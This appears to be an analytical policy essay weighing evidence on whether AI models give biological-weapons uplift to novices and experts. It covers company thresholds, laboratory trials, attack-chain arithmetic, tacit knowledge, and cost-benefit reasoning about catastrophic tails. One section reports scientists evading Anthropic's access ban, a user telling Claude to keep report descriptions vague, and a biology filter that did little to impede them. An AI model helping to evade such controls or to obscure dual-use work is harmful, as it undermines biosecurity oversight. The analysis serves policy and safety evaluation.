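Anthropic had changed the threshold by then. For Opus 4.5, it would have treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important signal, and Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have qualified. But in April 2026 the company was using a threshold of 1.8, which the model did not meet. The stricter threshold is defensible, since a plan with four critical errors would still fail, and Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that it might revise the number. But a threshold reassures officials only if the company can't move it as models approach it. Anyone who reads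 such a result should check the threshold in the previous system card.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for help to experts. In April, it applied to models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make scientists more productive. By June, according to its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic was instead asking whether a model could substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to new weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 could not, but that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success".

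So Mythos 5 does not cross the company's expert threshold, but the company says the model would probably help a team of experts build a new weapon. Whether the model would help such a team is much closer to what most people mean by expert uplift than whether it crosses the threshold.

That conclusion relied heavily on exercises without an internet-only group. In one, six biologists each worked with a specialist in language models on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which led Anthropic to suggest that the model had cancelled out the difference in expertise. If the teams had finished in random order, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five.

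Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. This would be a very large effect, but the time without AI was only estimated. A few teams working without a model would have provided a measured time for comparison.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for its September 2026 card on Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. Anthropic also reports that biologists who tried to plan an attack with the model gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, which indicates it saved an expert meaningful time. None of them rated it equal to a world-leading expert.

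An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell below the threshold, but objected that this judgement relied on the subjective views of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its conclusions about biological risk, although the company had done so for other risks. This matters more for claims about experts than for claims about novices, because much of the evidence about experts is opinion.

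### The missing laboratory trial

All of this evidence comes from written plans and answers. Anthropic noted when it reported the Opus 4.5 trial that a written plan may poorly predict what happens when someone tries to carry it out. As of early December 2026, no controlled trial of AI help for experts in a wet lab appears to be public. Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge, so some may be under way.

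One difficulty in testing experts is that they vary so much. A scientist three years past a PhD and the head of a virology laboratory are both experts, and a few people of either kind could change the result of a small trial. A crossover design would largely solve this. Each expert would do one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order, and researchers would compare that expert's two results.

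A crossover trial would also need far fewer people. A trial that splits experts into two groups needs about 100 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation (for a one-sided test at the 5% level). A crossover trial needs only about 20 if people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6. Organisers would have to find two harmless tasks of equal difficulty and make sure that what people learned from the model in the first task didn't help them in the second. Twenty experts are still expensive to hire, but a single AI company could afford them.

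### Which group would benefit first

The best argument for studying experts is that officials would learn of a risk sooner than if they waited for novices to succeed. Experts know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and can do the practical work, so they should be able to use a model's new abilities before novices can. By the time a trial finds that novices succeed with AI, experts may have been benefiting from it for a year or more.

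Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. The bad advice that novices received in the Active Site trial would probably have hindered people less if they could recognise it.

However, several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that it might only have seemed more helpful there, since people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field. The crop exercises also suggest that a model can help a generalist perform almost as well as a specialist, and an expert working on a familiar problem may have little to gain.

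Officials may therefore need to ask about people between novices and experts, such as biologists who have good laboratory skills but have never worked with viruses. Anthropic's planning trials recruited fairly similar people, who had doctoral training in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. A trial that gave such people real laboratory work would probably give earlier warning than another trial with undergraduates.

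### Why novice trials are still needed

Novice trials test the claim that officials were given. Soice and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI could create a much larger pool of capable attackers, including people without laboratory training, and this was the main reason for alarm. Testing whether AI helps virologists would neither confirm nor refute that warning.

Companies have also focused their rules on novices. OpenAI's "High" rating and the safeguards Anthropic introduced in 2025 both concern the help AI gives people without advanced training, so evidence about experts can't show whether those safeguards are needed.

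Expert uplift is also hard to separate from the ordinary benefits of a useful product, because companies sell these models to scientists as a way to be more productive. A rule triggered by any measurable gain among experts would cover every good model on the market. Anthropic ran into roughly this problem with the wording of its threshold. The distinction is clearer for novices, because a model that lets them do a dangerous kind of work they could not do before increases the number of potential attackers.

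Officials who want to know whether AI increases the number of people who could cause biological harm should ask for trials with novices. Officials worried about hostile governments or well-funded groups should ask for trials with trained people, and should ask what help the model gave them beyond what a search engine and a competent colleague would have provided.

### Scientists who were already using Claude

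Real use provides some evidence about who seeks this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. All five involved working scientists, and the users had got round the company's ban on access from their countries. They used Claude to plan studies, analyse data, draft grant applications, redesign molecules on a computer and write progress reports. One user told Claude to keep the descriptions in those reports vague.

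Anthropic says the cases are evidence of significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern" who evade its controls, not of imminent biological threats. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

The cases show that trained people with laboratories and funding want these models enough to break the rules to get them. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, so they don't show that experts are more likely than novices to seek such help. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity, but it looked specifically at users linked to adversarial state institutions, where it was bound to find mostly scientists. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

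The cases also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have done without Claude. One user had the model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. This surely saved time, but a scientist at a well-equipped laboratory could have written one anyway or used another company's model. In another case, Anthropic's filters had confined a researcher to the company's weakest models, and its staff estimated that the help was mostly clerical. That estimate is plausible, but the staff could see only the work done with Claude, not what the researcher would have done without it.

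The cases show a practical problem with treating novices as the only danger. In two of them, Anthropic's biological filter did little to impede the work. The filter worked as designed: it was meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons, and these users were scientists working on new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Even proof that a company's filters stop every novice would therefore not show that they would stop a trained team. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

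## Must the evidence cover the whole path or only one step?

Any attacker, novice or expert, would have to complete several very different steps, but most evidence so far concerns only one or a few of them. Peppin and colleagues point out that getting information is usually an early step, and that they knew of no study connecting help at that step with success at later ones. They want researchers to analyse the whole chain.

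### How the steps combine

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing all five is then their separate chances multiplied together.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 3.1% |
| 90% at one step, 50% at the other four | 5.6% |
| 70% at every step | 16.8% |
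| 1% at one step, 50% at the other four | 0.06% |
| 1% at one step, 90% at the other four | 0.66% |

A model that helps someone modestly at every step raises their chance of completing the chain more than fivefold, while a model that makes them excellent at only one step less than doubles it. Several small effects, each of which a trial could easily miss, might therefore add up to a large one.

The last two rows put numbers on the blocker test and show why sceptics find the chain reassuring. If one step succeeds only 1% of the time, the whole chain can't succeed more often than that, however much a model helps with the other steps. If that step depends on manual skill and equipment, an attacker would almost certainly fail even with perfect advice.

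But help with the other four steps still makes success about ten times as likely, unless the chance of success at the hard step is exactly zero. A single attacker would still almost certainly fail, but among a thousand attackers, the average number of successes would rise from less than one to six or seven.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Real steps are not independent, because a person who is careful and patient at one is likely to be careful and patient at the next. In the extreme case, the same half of people would pass all five steps, and the whole chain would succeed 50% of the time instead of 3%. Raising one step to 90% would then achieve nothing, since the extra people who passed it would fail at the others. So when steps depend on the same abilities, the whole chain is more likely to succeed, but help at a single step makes less difference.

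Attackers can also retry a step that fails. With three attempts at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises from 3% to 51%. This assumes that attackers notice when they have failed, are able to repeat the step, and are as likely to succeed on each new attempt as on the first. Somebody following a wrong plan will keep failing in the same way, so a model that can diagnose a failure may be more useful than one that only writes the first set of instructions.

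The table also assumes a single fixed route. One very hard step should reassure officials only if they know that every practical route includes it. Attackers might also recruit someone who already has the missing skill, which could turn a nearly impossible step into an ordinary one. But each new member might talk to the police and would make the group's work harder to coordinate.

### The Active Site trial, step by step

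Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the novices with AI had a higher completion rate than those without it at 21 of them. The exception was the last step of a core task, in which the AI group had been ahead until then. Yet slightly fewer people with AI completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.

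The score of 21 out of 22 in favour of AI is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the raw count implies. If each step were a separate coin toss, chance would favour AI that strongly only about one time in 180,000. But a group that is ahead early in a task usually stays ahead, so the result is closer to four coin tosses, one for each task. Using a statistical model that takes the order of the steps into account, Hong and colleagues estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI had helped people get further.

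In its summary, Active Site explains the gap between the steps and the whole by saying that the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances for each task. Its own figures show that the calculation isn't so simple:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first core task | 69% | 55% |
| Completed the second | 16% | 18% |
| Completed the third | 18% | 12% |
| Expected to complete all three, if independent | 2.0% | 1.2% |
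| Actually completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Multiplying the success rates gives figures that are far too low and puts the wrong group ahead, partly because nobody could attempt the third task without passing the first. Allowing for this raises the expected figures only to 2.9% and 2.2%. The rest of the gap probably arose because the same capable people tended to succeed at every task, although chance could also have contributed, since only nine people finished.

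If so, AI could have helped many weaker participants through the first task without increasing the number who finished all three. The researchers' pooled analysis is consistent with this. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, which would compound to 2.7-fold over three independent tasks. But the estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, partly because AI gave no advantage on one of the three tasks.

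An official who wants to know whether novices could do all this work with mid-2025 models should therefore use the result for the whole sequence. The step-level results are better as an early warning. Many more people reach the early steps, so a trial can detect a change there before enough people finish to show a change across the whole sequence.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The second core task, on which the AI group fell behind at the end, begins with decisions that people can make at a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, 21% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

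Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several options, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, 27 of the 60 were using a wrong choice, and another four had chosen correctly but used the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

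The team treats 41% as an upper limit because the people with bad plans might have failed at the hands-on work anyway, and may have been less able in general. Practical skill was clearly an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. But if all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. Better advice alone might therefore have doubled the success rate on this task. Even if the rate for the whole sequence had also doubled, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the change.

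The notebooks also show that more than half of those who requested materials ended with a plan that could not work, even though they had unlimited attempts. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI made their first request sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right materials.

According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes the reanalysis's conclusion that the trial's models gave less help than a current text-based source could have. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if somebody repeats the trial. But the finding is about the models' answers, and novices would still have to carry out the correct advice, which some of the 2025 participants couldn't do even with workable plans.

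### How large a barrier is hands-on skill?

Peppin and colleagues call the remaining barriers "formidable" and cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of US scientists, also treats physical production as a major bottleneck. It mostly covers specialised biological design tools, which it judged could not yet design a new virus with pandemic potential. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses. Design is therefore a weaker barrier than it was, and the reassuring argument now depends more on production. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, written for US lawmakers, adds that somebody has to build and test an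 AI design before anyone knows whether it works.

The best historical evidence for a high barrier comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The facilities received samples and extensive written instructions, but their staff could not make the weapons until the designers came to work beside them. One site took five years to achieve production, and much of that time went on adapting the process to local conditions, even after the designers had arrived.

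Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that written instructions leave out much of what their writers know. Some of that knowledge is spread across a team, with no single member having all of it. She also thinks that people in a secret programme learn more slowly, because the precautions that hide it make it harder to share what they know.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are strong evidence that even professionals can fail with instructions alone, but weaker evidence about a small group with a modern model. The Soviet facilities were trying to manufacture a military weapon, and a group that needed far less might avoid some of their problems. A model's users can also ask it follow-up questions, which the Soviet staff couldn't do with their instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this second point that people without basic skills can't judge whether a model's reply is right, and the Active Site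 notebooks support her.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under somebody experienced. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio reply that this treats very different skills as a single barrier. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
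| Following a procedure and spotting common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of this table are real barriers for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not need them. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and an annual competition in which about 7,500 students, some still in high school, engineer biological systems. Most of these people had teachers, equipment and no need for secrecy. The numbers show that many people can learn the skills, but not that they could learn them alone.

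The Active Site participants had no teachers, and their results support part of SecureBio's argument. About 80% mastered the basic manual skill in the warm-up. More than half of the internet-only group completed a core task that experts had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed each of the other two core tasks. Most participants learned some laboratory skills in eight weeks but did not complete the whole sequence.

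The two sides disagree most about whether the simplest dangerous route needs only the skills at the top of the table. SecureBio can't prove in public that it does without describing the route. Officials could ask SecureBio to make the case privately to specialists who disagree with it, including biologists and historians of weapons programmes.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than SecureBio. They conclude from conversations with three models from 2024 that AI can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. These conversations are only a demonstration, and Active Site's participants often got wrong advice from newer models. Brent and McKelvey also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. That warning is easier to defend, because officials who rely on a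 barrier ought to know how effective it is.

The barrier of hands-on skill might also fall without anyone learning to do the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that this work doesn't show a novice could do anything dangerous there. Still, it weakens the assumption that AI can help only with steps that involve information. Rodriguez and colleagues think that if novices can't overcome their lack of hands-on skill, biosecurity specialists should pay more attention to trained insiders and to AI agents that misuse automated or commercial laboratories.

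### Why complete proof could come only from an attack

An official who required proof covering everything from obtaining materials to using a weapon would be asking for a trial that no ethics board could approve. Researchers would have to recruit people, give half of them AI, and count how many in each group carried out an attack. Even if the trial stopped before anyone used a weapon, the successful participants would have made something dangerous and would know how to do it again. The organisers would probably also be breaking laws against biological weapons.

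Even Active Site's much safer trial needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee. Safety officers watched the participants throughout, and an advisory board considered the risks of publishing before it approved the paper.

Only a real attack could meet a demand for complete proof, and even that might not be enough, because a single attack has no comparison group. An official who insists on complete proof has in effect decided not to act before an attack, and possibly not after one. Somebody could defend that policy, perhaps because they think the danger is remote and the rules costly, but they should do so openly rather than present it as a neutral standard of evidence. Guerra argues for building several layers of defence before anyone has shown that AI-enabled weapons work.

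Most people who want evidence about the whole path are reasonably asking for an analysis of it, in which the evidence for each part can come from a different place. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to ask which stage a technology affects, whether its benefits extend to later stages, and what new expertise or complications it brings. She suggests observing scientists who already use AI in their experiments to see what it helps with and where it fails, which researchers could do now without creating a weapon. Peppin and colleagues likewise want experts in biology and risk management to examine how AI affects each stage, including access to materials, skills and laboratories.

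### What harmless stand-in tasks can establish

In a laboratory trial, participants work on a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. The trial can show whether AI helps people do practical work, where they get stuck, and how many would have succeeded without it. To apply the result to an attack, an official has to assume that the harmless task is similar enough to the dangerous one and that success at separate tasks would carry over to a complete project.

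Active Site says that its final core task is generally considered simpler than producing a more dangerous virus, so more novices would probably fail at producing the virus. But this doesn't show whether AI would help more or less with the harder task. A good adviser would have more to explain, but everyone might fail with or without advice.

The trial also can't show whether someone could complete a whole project independently, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and kept the tasks separate. Righetti, writing for METR, similarly notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work that they otherwise couldn't. He expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, and wants researchers to start testing designs for them now.

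A future trial could cover more of the path without using anything dangerous. Participants could plan a harmless project, buy what they needed on a budget, equip a basic workspace and use the result of each task in the next. This would cost more and be harder to supervise safely, but it would test how well participants join the stages together, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks most assessments ignore. Authorised testers could separately check controls on dangerous purchases, such as the screening of DNA orders. Officials would still have to rely on history, intelligence and expert judgement to assess an attacker's intentions and a weapon's effects.

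These gaps matter less for estimating AI's relative effect than for estimating the overall chance of success. If the steps are independent, and AI doubles people's success in the part of the chain that a trial covers without affecting the rest, it roughly doubles their chance of completing the whole chain, whatever the chances at the unmeasured steps. But a ratio doesn't show how likely success was to begin with, so officials also need an estimate of the chances at the unmeasured steps. They should ask for a range, with reasons for both ends.

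## How far should the chance of a catastrophe lower the bar?

Even an official with good estimates of AI's effect and of the chance of an attack still has to decide how likely the danger must be before a rule is worth having. Economists usually compare what the rule costs with the losses it should prevent. A measure is worth taking if

p × L × s > C

Here p is the probability that the claim about AI is true, L is the extra loss per year if it is true, s is the share of that loss that the measure would avert, and C is the measure's yearly cost. Dividing both sides by L × s gives the threshold probability, the lowest p at which the measure is worth its cost:

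threshold probability = C ÷ (L × s)

So no single standard of proof suits every regulation. If a measure costs twice as much, the claim has to be twice as likely to be true to justify it. If the loss is ten times as large, a tenth of the probability is enough.

The official doesn't need an exact probability, only a reason to think it is above or below the threshold. The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this break-even analysis in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). In his example, a rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule passes because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost.

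### A worked example

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other hypothetical abilities had a similar effect on the estimate.

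Suppose an official is weighing a claim that AI raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic by that much, 1.2 percentage points. Suppose also that each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people and that each death counts as a $10 million loss. The added loss would then be 1.2% × 100,000 × $10 million, or $12 billion a year. The official is considering two hypothetical measures. A safeguard would cost $50 million a year and avert a quarter of the added loss, and a ban would cost $10 billion a year and avert half.

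| Measure | Threshold if every epidemic kills 100,000 | Threshold if 1 in 100 kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 1.7% | 0.15% |
| Ban | None (it fails even if the claim is certain) | 15% |

In the first column, the ban would save at most $6 billion a year, which is less than it costs. In the second, one epidemic in 100 kills 100 million people instead of 100,000. This raises the average death toll to about 1.1 million and the added loss to about $132 billion a year, so the thresholds are 11 times lower.

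Both columns use the same models, trials and forecast of how often epidemics happen. They differ only in an assumption about the worst epidemic in a hundred, which nobody can measure. An official who thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true should reject the ban in the first column and adopt it in the second. An official who gives the claim even a 2% chance should adopt the safeguard in both columns, which makes it a much easier decision.

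The experts expected safeguards to work better than this example assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the same study, reports their estimates for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% without new protections, and at 0.4% if developers had to keep their leading models closed and hard to trick and companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would avert about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the estimate assumed that the most capable models stay closed, and downloadable models are now nearly as capable.

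### How good were the forecasts?

Most participants in that study thought models would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. They were badly wrong on one of the few questions anyone could check. That is a reason to doubt the panel's other estimates, though it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

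The forecasts of the Active Site laboratory trial were wrong in the other direction. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
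| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So experts underestimated how quickly models would pass the tests, but overestimated how much the models would help novices in a laboratory. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. The virologists mostly misjudged how well novices would do without AI, rather than how much AI would help them. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the novices' success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it.

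Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. They also estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems right, because the trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do, and its models will be about three years old in 2028.

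The forecasters differed from each other far more than they changed their own estimates between surveys. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then they had seen each other's answers as well as the result, so some may just have moved their estimates closer to everyone else's.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a more alarming result. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is a third of the one in the worked example, so using it in the first column would triple the safeguard's threshold to 5%. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group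 would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The first panel said the risk would be 1.5% once models matched the top virologists. The second panel answered after o3 had done so, and its median was still 0.3%. The panels had different members, so the comparison is loose. The later forecasters may have given the test less weight, or may have counted on the safeguards that companies had started to add. People may also exaggerate how much a hypothetical discovery would change their minds. If so, the 1.2-point increase is too large, and officials should treat it as an upper estimate of what these experts believe.

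### Why the tail decides

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk by combining several quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, and how many people would die. He considered AI that enabled a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a known virus and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that this AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of roughly $100 billion.

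The increase in probability is smaller than in the worked example, but the loss is eight times the $12 billion in the first column because Righetti's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. His figures are close to those in the second column, but they don't independently support them, since he also worked on the forecasting study and used its data.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and arrived at similar medians. Their ranges spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths. Righetti's own range for the yearly loss runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, the ban could never pass a cost-benefit test, while at the high end it would pass if the claim had a 2% chance of being true.

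Much of this depends on how quickly epidemics become rarer as they become larger. Suppose they come in four sizes, killing 100,000, 1 million, 10 million or 100 million people, and the yearly chance of an epidemic of any size again rises by 1.2 points.

| Each size is rarer than the last by a factor of | Average deaths | Share of expected deaths from the largest size | Threshold for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
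| 100 | 110,000 | 0.1% | None |
| 10 | 360,000 | 25% | 46% |
| 3 | 3.5 million | 71% | 5% |

An official can ignore the largest epidemics in the top row, but in the bottom row they account for most of the danger, and adding a still larger size would raise the average again. Officials can't tell from history which row is right for attacks that use AI, because no such attack has caused an epidemic.

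Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance alone can make extreme outcomes dominate the analysis. People have only a limited record from which to estimate how much outcomes vary. Once they allow for error in that estimate, extreme outcomes become more likely in their forecasts, and the distribution gets a fat tail, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

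Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that the poorer people are, the more a further loss hurts them, with no upper limit. As losses get larger, the harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite unless the analyst caps how bad things can get. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. The result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on that cap, and no realistic amount of data can determine where to set it.

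Weitzman described the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" and thought that anyone who leaves out the tail should have to justify doing so. But he wanted analysts to decide case by case how much the tail matters. He listed biotechnology and pandemics among about half a dozen possible catastrophes, and considered climate change more worrying than any of them. His argument about biotechnology concerned engineered crops. He reasoned that a gene that escapes from a farm is unlikely to outcompete wild plants, because countless genetic combinations have already arisen in nature. This argument offers little reassurance about people who are trying to do harm.

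The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that if a loss can be infinitely bad, a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in ten billion, or far less. He also examined collapses in national output since 1950 and found that their frequency falls too quickly with size for the theorem to apply, unless people are more averse to risk than they normally seem to be. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

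Nordhaus is right about the infinite version for biological attacks. An epidemic can't kill more people than exist, so at $10 million a death the loss has a ceiling. But he also describes a weaker kind of tail dominance, in which the answer settles as the analyst includes rarer events but the tail still has a large effect on it. The ban is a clear example, since a finite tail moves it from failing at any probability to passing at 5%.

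Nordhaus points out that the tail matters only if policy can change it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice between policies. The worked example assumed that the ban averts half of the largest epidemics as well as half of the smaller ones. Suppose instead that it averts none of the largest, because the only groups able to cause them have their own experts and don't need the models. The ban then fails however likely those epidemics are, just as it did without the tail. Anyone who cites a possible 100 million deaths in support of a measure should therefore have to explain how it would make those deaths less likely.

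*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers, uses forecasts of a very similar catastrophe. Forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2100, a genetically engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of the world's population within five years. The median expert on biological risk put it at 10.25%. Only about one superforecaster in ten gave a chance that high, and about as many put it at zero.

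The experts' figure works out to roughly 0.14% a year. The second column of the worked example gives a 100-million-death epidemic a chance of only 0.015% a year even with AI, which the median expert would think much too low. The paper adds that the most pessimistic forecasts fit best with a world in which the dangerous period has already begun, when a pause in science would come too late to help. By Nordhaus's reasoning, even a very high estimate of the danger is then a poor argument for a pause.

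### Should officials use these probabilities at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Much of their argument also applies to estimates of the chance of a biological catastrophe. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar things have happened, on a reliable theory, or on personal judgement. Extinction has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. The usual way to check someone's judgement is to look at their track record.

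A track record can't show whether somebody exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one common scoring rule, the first would need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

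There is more evidence in biology, from natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and a few attacks. But the figures in the worked example are almost as hard to check. If the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one is 97%. If the yearly chance is 1.5%, that only falls to 86%. So ten years without such an epidemic would barely help to choose between the two estimates.

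Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes the public an explanation, particularly when a policy imposes heavy burdens and some people bear more of them than others. Their example is a restriction on publishing AI models. Their argument is a good reason to distrust an estimate given without its reasoning. Righetti's estimate does better than most by this standard, because he sets out each assumption and anybody can change one and see how the result changes.

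It is a weaker reason to avoid probabilities altogether. An official who rejects the ban without giving a number is still acting as if the claim were less likely than the threshold. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy, partly because they let people see who has been right. That reason applies to forecasts of the Active Site trial, which had a result, but not to forecasts of epidemics that may never happen.

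Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends describing uncertainty in other ways as well. The threshold formula can help with this. Officials can use it to calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the ban, and then ask what evidence supports a probability that high, instead of asking experts how likely a catastrophe is.

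### Precaution has risks too

Officials who can't estimate probabilities might ignore them and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. According to an article in Lawfare, the rule is a justification for precautionary regulation of AI, and policymakers already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification although they can't fully quantify the risks.

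In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objected to precaution as a general rule because every option carries risks, so a regulator who tried to avoid all of them would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. A ban on capable biological models might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a vaccine for a natural pandemic. The worst outcome is millions of deaths from disease with or without the ban, so officials can't decide by maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

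In a 2024 article, Sunstein examines when maximin makes sense. The philosopher John Rawls thought it suited people who can't assign probabilities, who care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and who face an outcome they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner built a narrower precautionary principle on those conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

The danger from AI arguably meets all of these conditions except the one about gains. People care a great deal about the medicines that a broad ban might prevent, and would care much less about losing a chatbot's answers to a few dangerous questions, so Gardiner's principle supports a narrow safeguard much better than it supports a ban.

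### Possible limits on the tail

If an unmeasurable tail can justify almost anything, officials need some way to limit what people can claim about it.

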